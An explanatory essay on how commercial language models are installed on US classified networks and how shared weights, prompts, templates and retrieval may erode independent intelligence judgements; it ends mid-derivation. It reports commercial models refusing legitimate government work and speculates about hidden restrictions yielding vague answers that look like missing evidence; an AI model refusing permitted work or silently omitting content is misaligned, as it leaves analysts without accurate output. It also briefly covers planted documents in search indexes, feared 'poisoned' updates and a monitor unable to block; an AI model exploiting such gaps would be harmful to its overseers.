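# Frontier AI models on classified networks and the independence of intelligence analysis

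## Intelligence analysis, classified networks and language models

Intelligence analysis turns what a government's agents, satellites and listening stations collect into judgements that its leaders can act on. According to *How the IC Works*, the U.S. Intelligence Community's official public guide, eighteen organisations share this work in the United States. Since 2024 some of their analysts have had large language models, which are the same kind of program as the public chatbots. The most capable general-purpose models at any given time are called frontier models. Commercial developers sell them, and the government runs them on classified networks, which it keeps off the public internet and clears for secret or top-secret material. The Defense Department evidently does a good deal of AI work on these networks. In September 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic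 by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the department was about to move all such work away from one developer, Anthropic.

### From an intercept to a finished assessment

The official guide describes intelligence work as a cycle of six steps: planning, collection, processing, analysis, dissemination and evaluation. Critics have long complained that the actual work is much less orderly, but the cycle is good enough for following one item through the system.

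In a hypothetical case, an army has massed near the border of a US ally, and the president's advisers want to know whether it will attack or is only holding an exercise. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts a phone call in which two officers discuss sending fuel trucks forward. A satellite photographs a row of large tents that could be a field hospital. In the capital, a CIA officer meets an agent who has heard that the troops will go home on Friday. All of this is raw intelligence, the usual term for material that nobody has yet thoroughly examined and evaluated.

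None of this is much use until it has been processed. Someone has to decrypt and translate the call, someone else has to measure the tents, and the agent's story needs a note on who he is and how he could know it. Processing already involves judgement. A translator who writes "supplies" where the officer meant "ammunition" has changed the evidence for everyone who reads it later. NSA then issues a report on the call and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) issues one on the tents, each based on a single type of collection. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) oversees the agencies. Its *What is Intelligence?* contrasts such reports with "all-source" ones, which draw on every type available.

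All-source analysts answer the advisers' question. They read the reports alongside everything else in the files, see that the reports conflict, and decide how much weight to give each. *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024) describes the typical product as a central argument supported by a few strong pieces of evidence. The paper came out of workshops that the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank, held with an Australian counterpart. SCSP notes that people mostly gather and weigh this evidence by hand, so they can easily miss a key piece. For example, an analyst who never sees the agent's remark about Friday could write a well-argued warning of a war that nobody is planning.

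Reviewers, usually starting with the analyst's own managers, then check the draft against written standards. McMahon (2024), in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, traces these standards to a law that Congress passed in 2004, after the faulty 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. The resulting rule, Intelligence Community Directive 203, requires analysts, among other things, to describe how good their sources are, explain their uncertainty, analyse alternatives, and distinguish the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgements. McMahon, a government analyst, illustrates the last requirement with an account of a surveillance operation. It should record that the driver went through red lights and the wrong way down a one-way street, not merely that he drove "evasively", because readers need those details to check that conclusion.

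An agency can publish a paper alone or first coordinate it with other agencies, sending the draft to analysts there who follow the same subject so they can object. In the invented case, a military analyst might reply that this army moves the same amount of fuel every October, which would change the paper more than further editing within the agency.

The process ends with finished intelligence, an assessment that analysts have written and reviewed for decision-makers. The President's Daily Brief is the best-known way of delivering it. SCSP also describes others, including a secure website and a briefer who supports one senior official for a long period. The official's follow-up questions then restart the process.

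### The agencies and the joint estimate

ODNI's *Intelligence Community* divides the eighteen organisations into two independent agencies (ODNI itself and the CIA), nine parts of the Defense Department and seven parts of other departments. Only a few matter much to the argument about independent judgement.

The CIA does all-source analysis on almost any foreign subject and belongs to no department, so it has no department's policy to defend. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) also does all-source analysis, but focuses on foreign armed forces and writes for commanders and defence officials. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) is far smaller, has no spies or satellites of its own, and writes mainly for diplomats. NSA and NGA also employ many analysts, but they mostly specialise in one kind of evidence, signals at NSA and imagery at NGA.

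Analysts in three main places form all-source judgements about the massed army, and all of them read the same NSA report of the same telephone call. Their independence was never complete, because if the translator got the word wrong, all three started from the wrong word. But three people with different training, managers and customers each had to make sense of the evidence.

On the largest questions, the agencies write a joint document called a National Intelligence Estimate. It gives the intelligence community's judgement on a subject, usually with a forecast. The National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts under the Director of National Intelligence, runs the drafting. Representatives of the agencies argue over the text, and the agency heads approve it. An agency that still disagrees can record its dissent in the document under its own name. A president will naturally have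 more confidence in a judgement that all the agencies share, and that confidence is justified to the extent that they reached the judgement separately.

### Secret and top-secret networks

US rules classify information by the harm a leak could do. Information is secret if officials would expect a leak to cause serious damage to national security, and top secret if they would expect exceptionally grave damage. Some material, particularly if it could reveal a source or collection method, is also held in compartments that require separate approval to access.

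The two grades travel on different networks. SIPRNet, the Secret Internet Protocol Router Network, carries material up to secret and reaches many military users. JWICS, the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System, carries top-secret and compartmented material and hosts much all-source analysis. If the intercepted call is top secret, even a very capable model on SIPRNet cannot have access to it, so the model's answer about the massed army will omit the fuel trucks.

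People often call classified networks "air-gapped", which strictly means that they have no connection to other networks and that data cross only when a person carries them, for example on a disk. But real classified networks span the world on encrypted lines, and guarded gateways pass approved files between classification levels. In announcements about AI, the term usually means only that the system has no link to the public internet. A model inside cannot look something up on the open web, and its developer cannot monitor its use or change the model from outside.

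The Defense Department also uses a scale called Impact Levels when it rents cloud computing. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the department's networks, sets out the levels in its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025). A level reflects how sensitive the data are and how much harm would follow if they leaked, became corrupted or went offline. The four levels are numbered 2, 4, 5 and 6 because the department merged levels 1 and 3 into their neighbours.

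| Impact Level | Data it covers | Main route for defence users |
|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Public information and low-sensitivity unclassified data | The internet |
| IL4 | Controlled unclassified information, such as data that a law or policy tells agencies to protect | NIPRNet, the department's unclassified network |
| IL5 | Controlled unclassified information that needs more protection, and unclassified national security systems | NIPRNet |
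| IL6 | Classified information up to secret | SIPRNet |

At IL6, a cloud provider must dedicate the entire infrastructure of its classified service to government use and separate it from its other systems. DISA still expects the classified service to be "an exact or close copy" of the provider's commercial one.

That scale has no level 7, but the War Department, the administration's new name for the Defense Department, referred to "Impact Level 7 (IL7)" without defining it when it announced its May 2026 agreements with eight AI companies. DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025), the companion volume for offices that buy cloud services, has only levels 2, 4, 5 and 6, and both guides leave anything above secret to other policies. DISA does not seem to have added a level since those editions came out in January 2025. Knox Systems' *What Is DoD Impact Level 4?*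 (2026), a vendor's explainer and so not the best authority, still lists four under the December 2025 edition. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) called IL7 "a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems", which is probably right. IL7 means roughly top secret, but DISA's cloud guides do not list the requirements a system must meet to earn the label.

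### What a language model is

A language model is, physically, a very large file of numbers called weights, together with fairly simple software that does arithmetic with them. Given some text, the arithmetic produces a probability for every possible next token (a token is a word or a piece of one). If θ stands for the weights and *c* for the text so far, the model computes

$$p_\theta(\text{next token} \mid c).$$

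The software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to *c*, and repeats until the answer is complete.

The weights get their values in training. The developer runs an enormous body of text, the training data, through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. Anything the finished model can state about foreign armies without looking it up comes from this process. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, for instance to make the model follow instructions, decline certain requests or handle military vocabulary. It usually changes the weights much less than the initial training does.

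After that the weights normally stay fixed. Neither a conversation nor copying the file onto SIPRNet or JWICS changes them. The context, *c*, varies from one use to the next. It consists of the analyst's question, any standing instructions from the agency, and any accompanying documents.

The model usually gets documents through retrieval. Last night's intercept isn't in any commercial model's training data, so separate software searches the agency's files for passages that look relevant to the question and adds them to the context for the model to use in its answer. According to SCSP, retrieval improves the answer and makes the model less likely to infer something false from statistical patterns in its training data. However, the search software also selects which passages the model receives. If it returns eight passages and the agent's remark about Friday ranks ninth, the answer won't reflect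 that remark.

### One set of weights, many analysts

If two analysts give the same model the same question and documents, θ and *c* are identical, and so are the probabilities. The two answers can then differ only through chance in how tokens are picked, which agencies can almost eliminate with a setting.

Analysts will word their questions differently, but they will tend to get the same substance in other words, because training pushes a model towards similar predictions for sentences that mean similar things. Fine-tuning often narrows the range of answers further, because it rewards one preferred style.

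Suppose that, given the documents about the massed army, the model has a 90 per cent chance of concluding "exercise" and a 10 per cent chance of concluding "attack". If ten analysts in three agencies ask it separately, on average nine will get "exercise". Their answers are ten draws from a single distribution, so the nine that agree add no information about the army beyond what the distribution already contained, even though they look from outside like a strong consensus with one dissenter. If the 90 per cent is a mistake, perhaps because the training data hold many accounts of harmless exercises by this army and few of its surprise attacks, the same mistake affects all ten analysts.

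The calculation is too pessimistic for real work. Analysts at different agencies have access to different files, so retrieval gives the model different context for each. A pointed question ("what would we expect to see if this were an attack?") can produce a quite different answer from a neutral one. Most importantly, analysts have knowledge of their own and can reject the model's answer. How often they do so is an empirical question, and much of the following discussion of the arrangement's safety depends on it.

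Models also bring a real benefit, because an analyst with one can get through far more reporting and may find the remark about Friday that she would otherwise have missed. In 2024 SCSP was hopeful about this, and suggested that parts of the process with "a heavy amount of human redundancy", such as review, could probably become more efficient. Some of that redundancy is no doubt waste, but an organisation chart does not distinguish it from useful redundancy, such as the military analyst who remembers how much fuel the army moves every October.

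Suppose analysts at the CIA, DIA and INR each ask the model on JWICS to summarise the reporting on the massed army. Each corrects the summary, adds a judgement and signs it, and the estimate goes to the president with a statement that all three agencies agree. The formal process is unchanged, since three agencies still sign and each can still dissent. But do analysts' judgements still count as separate if many of them consult the same model?

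## How a commercial model is installed on a classified network

An analyst on JWICS uses a model through other software and never handles its weights directly. She types a question into a window, and the software adds instructions, searches for relevant documents, runs the model and presents the answer. Engineers call this whole system a stack. Different organisations build its layers, and several agencies may use the same layer, so two analysts can share much of the same stack even if their models come from different developers.

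The best-documented example dates from November 2024, when Anthropic and Palantir announced that US intelligence and defence agencies could use Anthropic's Claude 3 and 3.5 models. Anthropic supplied the model weights. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, supplied the computers and SageMaker, the service that runs models on them. Palantir, which sells data software to armies and intelligence agencies, supplied the program that users saw. A lawsuit between Anthropic and the Defense Department has since revealed much more about how the arrangement works than the press release, which made it sound smooth.

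### The data centre

A cloud region is a group of data centres that one provider runs as a single system. Providers build separate regions for classified work, with their own machines and staff with security clearances. AWS and Microsoft Azure each have a Secret cloud and a Top Secret cloud, and Google and Oracle also run classified clouds.

Agencies rent space in these regions. The provider keeps the machines running, while each agency controls its own accounts and files. Agencies in the same region share hardware, so they all lose the model if the region fails. A shortage of chips is less disruptive than a failure but probably more common. When demand rises in a classified region, the provider can't use spare capacity from its public cloud, so analysts may have to use a smaller or older model than the one they use at home.

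Sometimes the government runs the model on its own computer. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that its Venado supercomputer, which had moved to a classified network earlier that year, was running o3, OpenAI's latest reasoning model at the time. The installation also serves researchers at the other nuclear weapons laboratories, who share Venado.

### Moving the weights

Someone then has to get the weights into the data centre. The leading commercial developers mostly don't publish the size of their models, but a model with 500 billion weights, each stored in two bytes, would take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

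According to *The classified frontier* (2026), an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos in May 2025 with armed security officers and locked metal briefcases that held the weights of o3. The story comes from a newsletter essay, so the details may not be reliable, but the laboratory confirms that the model runs there. Cloud providers say little about how they load models onto their classified regions. They could carry the weights in on drives or send them through one of the guarded gateways between networks.

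The officers were there because the weights are a developer's most valuable property, and anyone who steals the file can run the model. The file could also be damaged or altered during the move. Engineers can check for this by computing a short fingerprint of the file, called a hash, before and after the move. If the two hashes match, the copy is exact, including every mistake the model had learned before it left the developer.

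The developer's part in running the model largely ends at this point. In the lawsuit, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) treats it as undisputed that Anthropic only provides the model, either to the Defense Department or to a main contractor. Afterwards the company can't access it, change it or shut it down. Much of this comes from a declaration by Anthropic's own head of public-sector work, normally a reason for doubt, but the government offered no evidence against it and dropped its earlier claim that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation.

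### Authorisation and testing

Officials must approve the system's security before an agency can use it. DISA approves cloud services at Impact Level 6. Top-secret intelligence systems fall under Intelligence Community Directive 503, which requires a responsible official to accept any remaining risk.

Approval can take a long time. Washington Technology's *Microsoft's Azure OpenAI authorized for all defense operations* (2025) reports that GPT-4 arrived in Microsoft's Top Secret cloud in May 2024. According to Phillips (2025), in *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels*, the service through which Microsoft offers OpenAI's models received its top-secret authorisation only in early 2025, and its IL6 authorisation that February. The gap may explain a conflicting claim by Amodei (2026), who writes in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions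 with the Department of War* that Anthropic, which he heads, was the first frontier AI company to deploy its models on classified networks. His claim can be true if one counts only authorised use, or if one counts GPT-4 as Microsoft's deployment and not OpenAI's.

A developer saves time by installing its model on a system that officials have already approved. FedScoop's *Anthropic drops Claude Gov for natsec customers* describes partnerships with approved cloud providers as the usual way for AI companies to expand in government. In 2024, Claude went into an IL6 environment that Palantir already had on AWS. Anthropic still needed a top-secret clearance as a company, which took 18 months of vetting.

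Security approval mainly concerns leaks, break-ins and failures, and doesn't establish that a model is right about foreign armies. The court order also describes a separate round of tests for that. Each time a new Claude model is due, the cloud providers and the department try it on prompts that resemble real work, then compare its behaviour with that of other models and with human answers. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises the tests.

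These tests should catch a generally poor model. They are much less likely to catch a rare, specific mistake, such as a habit of dismissing one army's preparations for war as an exercise, because a tester would have to think of checking that army. Comparison with an earlier model doesn't help if the earlier model made the same mistake. The human answers are the better check here, if the people who wrote them know the subject.

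### The integrator's layer

A model installed by itself on a classified server can answer questions, but it has no information about who is using it or where the agency keeps its reports. The integrator's software connects the model to the agency's users and reports. In the 2024 arrangement, this software was Palantir's AI Platform (AIP), which ran in Palantir's own accredited environment.

The integrator's layer also adds text to what the user types. A system prompt is a standing instruction placed before every question, such as to cite report numbers and write in the agency's style. A template is a prepared request behind a button. An analyst who clicks "summarise threat reporting" may send the model half a page of instructions that somebody else wrote months ago. If the instructions are to list "the most serious signs of hostile intent", the summary will emphasise those signs, whichever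 model writes it. The agency's staff can write system prompts and templates themselves or use the ones that come with the product.

Palantir doesn't depend on one developer's model. Phillips names the company as an early user of OpenAI's models in Microsoft's Secret and Top Secret clouds. The same screens, and presumably some of the same templates, can therefore run with Claude at one agency and a GPT model at another. For the same reason, the Defense Department can remove Claude from Maven, a military intelligence system that Palantir builds, and keep the rest.

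The integrator is also closer to the users than the developer is. Fortune (2026) reported that after US forces raided Venezuela in January 2026, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the operation had involved Claude. Anthropic described the question as routine, while the Pentagon and Palantir took it as a possible threat to their access. Anthropic evidently couldn't look up the answer itself. Fortune also quoted Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, who recalled fearing an outage or a refusal in the next operation of that kind. The fear of a refusal is reasonable even though the developer can't switch the model off, because a model trained to decline certain requests will still decline them inside a sealed network.

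### Documents and access rules

The installed model still lacks current intelligence, such as last night's intercept. An agency could in principle train it on secret reports, but the model can't restrict what it has learned according to each user's clearance, so any user might extract information she isn't cleared to see. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) describes the usual solution, which is retrieval with access rules. The agency keeps the secrets in separate document libraries, and the model reads from them only when it answers a question.

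Intelligence files come in odd formats, so companies such as Unstructured, whose head is a former CIA analyst, first convert them into searchable text. Software then cuts the text into passages. A second, smaller model, called an embedding model, turns each passage into a vector, or list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. Together, the vectors form the search index.

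When the analyst asks something, the embedding model turns her question into a vector *u* as well. A common way to score passage *i*, with vector *vᵢ*, is by the angle between the two:

$$s_i = \frac{u \cdot v_i}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v_i \rVert}.$$

The score is 1 if the vectors point the same way and falls as the meanings become less similar. The system leaves out every passage the analyst isn't cleared to read, ranks the others and gives the model the top *k*, perhaps eight.

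A lot can go wrong here without anyone noticing. The conversion may lose a table. The index may still hold a report that its agency has withdrawn, or a document that an adversary planted. If an administrator sets the access rules too loosely, the analyst sees secrets that she shouldn't. If the rules are too tight, the model writes a confident answer from only part of the file, and the answer won't mention what's missing because the model never received it. In German's example, an Iraq analyst can't get answers about China because her library holds no secret documents on it. Restricting access this way is good security, but it is also another reason why analysts who use the same weights can get different answers.

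Agencies may also share the embedding model their search software uses, which is easy to overlook. When AWS first offered models through its Bedrock service in the Top Secret cloud, in January 2025, the only embedding model was its own Titan Text Embeddings v2, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock launches with Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock is now available* (2025) reports that Bedrock launched in a Secret region that November with the same embedding model. Customers can build their search with other tools, and AWS doesn't disclose how many do. But the search software of those who use Titan tends to miss the same kinds of passage, even in entirely separate files.

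### Logs, updates and the air gap

A developer can learn a lot from its public service, but Anthropic sees much less of how Claude Gov, the government version of its models, is used. Anthropic's commercial safeguards detect some kinds of harmful use as it happens and can intervene, while Claude Gov has only a limited monitor. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the monitor records a risk score for each prompt but can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores. Anthropic can't see the prompts either, and it can enforce its rules against certain uses only by contract because it has no technical means to do so. AWS also promises that its Bedrock service doesn't keep customer queries or pass them to model providers.

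That leaves the agency and its contractors to keep records, but doing so means storing secrets in another place. For this reason, according to German, secure systems often delete questions and answers when a session ends. The deletion makes it harder to learn later why an assessment went wrong. If three agencies warned of an attack that never came, an investigator would need the prompts, the passages that the search returned and the version of the model to find out whether the three drafts began from one machine-written summary. Companies such as Arize AI sell tools that monitor retrieval systems for errors, but an agency has to decide to keep the data.

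Anthropic can't send a small correction to a Claude model on a classified network, as a developer could with ordinary software. It has to train a new model, which completely replaces the old one after another round of tests. Until then, the installed copy stays the same and becomes outdated. It lacks information about recent events, such as a general taking command last month. If commercial users discover that the model misreads a military abbreviation, the developer may fix the public version long before anyone fixes the copy on JWICS.

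A replacement model can also bring new mistakes to every agency that installs it. The government eventually rested its court case on this danger, arguing that Anthropic might deliberately supply a "poisoned" update. The judge found no basis for suspecting sabotage and noted the government's concession that Claude is no riskier in itself than any other model whose workings nobody can inspect. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) predicted an appeal, and Anthropic is contesting a separate designation before another court in Washington. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that two of the three judges at a hearing there in May suggested that the unpredictability of AI and distrust of the vendor might be enough to justify the designation. Motive matters less for the independence of analysis than it does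 in court, because an accidental error in a new version would spread in the same way as a deliberate one.

The air gap stops outsiders from reaching the model over the internet and keeps secret questions from leaking out that way. It also means the model can't get recent news unless someone imports it.

Mistakes in a model's weights enter the network with the model file. The court order lists as a known risk of language models that their answers may reflect skewed or mistaken judgements in the training data. Copies on SIPRNet and JWICS may run in different buildings with no connection between them and still share every such mistake.

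### Other ways in

An agency can use a model directly through its cloud provider, without an integrator. Bedrock offers models from several companies through a single interface, to which the agency's programmers connect their own software. Microsoft offers OpenAI's models in much the same way, and FedScoop reported that this was how GPT-4o became available for top-secret work. The agency then writes its own prompts and decides what users see, so it shares fewer templates with others, but it has to find people who can do this work well. Many agencies will probably accept their provider's search tool, such as Microsoft's Azure AI Search, and so lose some of the independence they gained.

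A third possibility is for the agency to keep its own repository of approved models for staff to choose from. The CIA has one, and an official has said that it can offer some new models within seven to ten days of their release. That would be quick. GPT-4 reached Microsoft's Top Secret cloud about fourteen months after OpenAI released it, and Claude Gov Sonnet 4.5 was available in Amazon's Secret region roughly eight weeks after the public version of Sonnet 4.5. The models available to the CIA that quickly are probably those whose weights anyone may download, which are the easiest to bring in because no company has to negotiate the handover. Microsoft's classified clouds also let customers run such models.

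Ten days leaves little time for testing. But a repository, unlike a single built-in model, lets an analyst ask a second model the same question. The agency can also keep an old version after the developer has replaced it, and check whether an answer changed because of new evidence or only because of new weights. How much this helps depends on whether the CIA's models make different mistakes, and on whether busy analysts ever choose a model other than the default.

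Some networks have not reached this stage. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*, citing Politico, describes a joint task force that Cyber Command and the NSA set up in spring 2026 to work out how to run commercial models safely on the most highly classified systems. If other agencies adopt the task force's methods, they will use the same tests and so miss any problems those tests don't catch.

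### One question on its way through

In the earlier example of the army on the ally's border, a DIA analyst logs in on JWICS and asks, "Is this army preparing to attack?" The integrator's software checks who she is and which compartments she may read. She has clicked the button for a threat summary, so the software inserts her question into a template and puts the system prompt in front.

The embedding model turns the question into a vector, and the search scores each passage by its similarity to that vector. NSA's report of the call about fuel trucks scores 0.62, and NGA's report on the tents scores 0.58. The CIA's report from its agent, who heard that the troops will go home on Friday, scores only 0.38 because a sentence about soldiers going home isn't very similar to a question about an attack. The eighth-best passage scores 0.41, so the search leaves out the agent's report. The model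 receives the instructions, the question and eight passages, and writes that preparations are consistent with an attack. The analyst gets four paragraphs with report numbers. Everything in them is in the reports, and she has no sign that anything is missing.

Nearly every part of that stack could also serve an analyst at the CIA or INR.

| Component | Who controls it | How agencies come to share it | Mistake that would spread |
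|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer until delivery, then nobody except by replacement | They install the same model, even on separate networks | A false belief about this army from the training data |
| System prompt | The agency or the integrator | They keep the supplied wording or copy another agency's | An instruction to be brief that removes doubts |
| Integrator's templates | The integrator, sometimes with agency staff | They buy the same product | A request for signs of attack and none for signs of an exercise |
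| Embedding model and search index | The cloud provider, integrator or agency | They use the provider's default or a common index | The agent's remark ranks ninth everywhere |
| Document store | The agencies that write and file the reports | They subscribe to the same reports or use a joint library | A mistranslated call that nobody has corrected |

Vendors often announce which models they have installed, so outsiders can learn something about the first row, but information about the other rows is rarely public. The number of models is therefore a poor measure of the agencies' independence, and can overstate or understate it.

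Suppose the CIA uses a GPT model and the DIA uses Claude, both through Palantir's software and with the threat template. Both models list fuel, tents and troop numbers, but neither mentions that the army might be on exercise, because the template has no question about that. The agencies make the same mistake even though their models come from rival companies, and a director who hears that two separate systems agree would put too much weight on the agreement.

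INR, by contrast, might run the same Claude weights as DIA but write its own prompts and keep its own files. Those files might include embassy cables from earlier years that describe the fuel this army moves every October, and its prompt might ask for the best peaceful explanation as well as the worst case. The same model would then answer "probably an exercise". INR and DIA would still share any error that comes from the weights, such as a misreading of an officer's slang in the transcript. But they wouldn't share this one, and their disagreement would give both a reason to go back and look for the report about Friday.

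## Model versions made for government users

When DIA and INR both run Claude, they may share a version that differs slightly from the public one. A government version can have different weights, or it can be the ordinary model with different software and a different contract. Only different weights could remove a mistake that the public model has learned, such as one about an army on a border. Product names don't show which kind of version an agency has, because vendors use words like "custom" and "tailored" for both.

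### Claude Gov

Claude Gov is the clearest case of a changed model. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) claims four improvements over ordinary Claude. The models refuse less often when users give them classified material, and they are better at understanding intelligence and defence documents, using languages and dialects that matter to national security, and interpreting cybersecurity data. Anthropic announced them in June 2025, but the Defense Department had been using them since March, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

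Before Claude Gov, agencies used ordinary models. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* reports that government customers could already get Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku through AWS. Anthropic probably adapted Claude Gov from its public models rather than training it from scratch, although the article quotes the company's head of public-sector work calling it "custom-built". Claude Gov Sonnet 4.5 shares its name with a public model and reached Amazon's Secret region about eight weeks after that model came out. Eight weeks is enough to adapt a finished model, while a separate frontier model would have meant paying for two enormous training runs.

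The claim about refusals has some outside support. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and Anthropic worked with the government and other companies to fix the problem. The incident shows that a commercial model's limits can obstruct legitimate government work, but not how well Claude Gov removes those limits. The CDC might also have needed only a change of settings.

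The other three claims rest mainly on Anthropic's word. The company also told the court that its government customers had only praised Claude's performance, apart from the argument over permitted uses. This praise is weak evidence of accuracy. Customers complain about a refusal because it stops their work, but an analyst may not discover for months that an answer about a foreign army was wrong. Even then, she can't show Anthropic the classified documents that would explain the mistake.

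Anthropic loosened its contract terms as well. By January 2026, its policy for the Defense Department's platform partners allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection. It still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, the two restrictions that led to the break with the department. Terms like these don't change the model's weights, so an agency with loose terms could still be using the ordinary Claude.

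### The counterparts from other companies

OpenAI has two separate arrangements with the Defense Department. One is ChatGPT Mil, which opened in August 2026 on GenAI.mil, the department's site for using commercial chatbots on unclassified work. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) calls it a custom version, but the differences it lists are mostly government hosting and the isolation of users' data. It also mentions safeguards "at the model and platform level", which might involve some change to the weights. MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil* says the features (chat, files, projects and custom GPTs) come from the commercial service. *OpenAI lancia ChatGPT Mil, la "versione militare" di ChatGPT*, from the Italian trade site IlSoftware.it, concludes that the main difference from public ChatGPT is the environment in which it runs, which seems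 right.

Under the other arrangement, which covers classified networks, OpenAI undertakes to provide its models only through the cloud, with safety software that it runs itself (*Our agreement with the Department of War*, 2026). This software includes classifiers, separate programs that check for forbidden uses. OpenAI says that it isn't supplying models with the "guardrails off", and that other developers have reduced their guardrails for national security customers. If both companies' accounts are accurate, Anthropic changed the model and left it with a monitor that can't block anything, whereas OpenAI kept the model's restrictions and added outside checks. An analyst could therefore get an answer from Claude Gov and a refusal from a GPT model, even if both models would have reached the same conclusion.

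OpenAI also writes that it had held back from a classified contract because its safeguards weren't ready. It can only mean a contract directly with the Defense Department, since o3 was already running at Los Alamos and Microsoft was offering GPT-4 in its Top Secret cloud. A March 2026 update narrows the agreement further. The department affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, wouldn't use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. That presumably excluded DIA too, although Microsoft's cloud offered another way to get OpenAI's models.

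Microsoft's announcements mostly concern security approval for the service that runs OpenAI's models, so its classified customers probably get the ordinary weights, hosted differently and perhaps with different filters.

Google's Gemini for Government became the first product on GenAI.mil in December 2025. Breaking Defense (2026) described the site's three chatbots, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT, as "modified versions of the publicly available models". The modifications could be new weights, but they could equally be a new login and stricter data storage. Grok is xAI's model, though the department attributes the government product to Starshield AI. ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* lists features of Grok for Government, such as a choice of reasoning modes, configurable workspaces and reusable "playbooks". These features belong to the product around the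 model. By February 2026, xAI also had a deal to start running Grok on the classified cloud, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026).

The term "military-tuned" is probably shorthand for a government product, and it is poor evidence that anyone has trained a model to think like a military analyst. DefenseScoop, a defence technology news site, referred to early deployments of "military-tuned" frontier models in September 2026, in the summary above a report by Vincent. In the report itself, Vincent writes "government-tuned", applies the term to the models that had just arrived on GenAI.mil, and describes no tuning. Those models handle unclassified work. Oliverio (2026) notes in *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* that the department is developing its classified AI for combat operations separately.

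One official told Vincent they could get as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems. The official blamed missing features, such as the ability to build agents (programs in which a model carries out several steps by itself) or to use GenAI.mil inside an email inbox. A worse model could also slow someone down, but the official didn't mention one.

### Which changes affect judgement

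Fine-tuning can change the conclusions a model produces from the same documents. For example, Intelligence Community Directive 203 defines "likely" as a probability of 55 to 80 per cent. A commercial model might treat "an attack is likely" as near certainty and write a much more alarming summary than the report justifies. Training on intelligence documents could correct this. Better language skills could matter even more, because a model that recognises an officer's slang for ammunition won't translate it as "supplies".

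Changing when a model refuses mainly affects access. If a model stops at a "Top Secret" heading, the analyst who pasted in the document can't use it, and removing the refusal lets her continue. But refusals are concentrated in certain subjects, so they can also skew her analysis. Suppose she wants to know whether a factory's purchases fit a nerve-agent programme, and the model refuses to discuss how nerve agents are made. Her assessment may then rely too much on satellite pictures. After an outright refusal, she at least knows to look elsewhere. If the model instead gives a vague answer that omits the sensitive part, she may mistake the omission for a lack of evidence.

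The government raised a related concern in its dispute with Anthropic, that the company might have built undisclosed guardrails into its products, according to Lawfare. A federal appeals court appeared receptive to such concerns. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a reposted news item, reports that the court voted two to one in September to uphold one of the two designations of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. The judges found "ample support" for the view that the restrictions built into Claude endangered national security. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Whatever the courts decide, an agency would need to test the model for hidden restrictions on the subjects its analysts cover, because a vague answer caused by a restriction looks much like one caused by a lack of knowledge.

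A system prompt can change what a model refuses or how it makes assessments, without any training. Telling the model that the user is a cleared analyst may stop some refusals. Telling it to "always give the worst plausible case first" would change its assessment of, for example, an army on a border. It is therefore hard for outsiders to tell what a vendor has done, since a model can refuse less because of new weights or one sentence added to its system prompt.

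Adding agency documents through retrieval also leaves the model's weights unchanged, but it can affect a conclusion more than fine-tuning does because it can supply recent information, such as an intercept from the night before. The model can still misread that intercept in the same way the public version would.

A custom GPT is a saved set of instructions and files that other people can reuse, and the Defense Department promotes Grok's playbooks as a way to capture and spread institutional knowledge. A popular playbook for judging military build-ups could spread one office's mistakes to others, just as an integrator's template could.

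Hosting and usage terms determine who may use the model, on which data and for what purpose. They affect analytic judgements only indirectly, for instance by leaving an agency with an older model or barring it from asking about a subject.

### Why the base model's mistakes probably survive

Anthropic doesn't describe in its announcement how it made Claude Gov, but a common way of tuning a model shows why old mistakes tend to persist. The developer rewards answers that graders like and penalises the model for moving too far from the original. Let *p₀* be the original model's probabilities, *r(y)* the reward for an answer *y*, and *β* the strength of the penalty. Training then looks for the probabilities *p* that maximise

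$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0).$$

The first term is the average reward. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far *p* has moved from *p₀*. The best solution multiplies each original probability by exp(*r(y)*/*β*) and rescales the results so that they add up to one. For the two possible conclusions about the army, this gives

$$\frac{p(\text{exercise})}{p(\text{attack})}=\frac{p_0(\text{exercise})}{p_0(\text{attack})}\;e^{(r_{\text{exercise}}-r_{\text{attack}})/\beta}.$$

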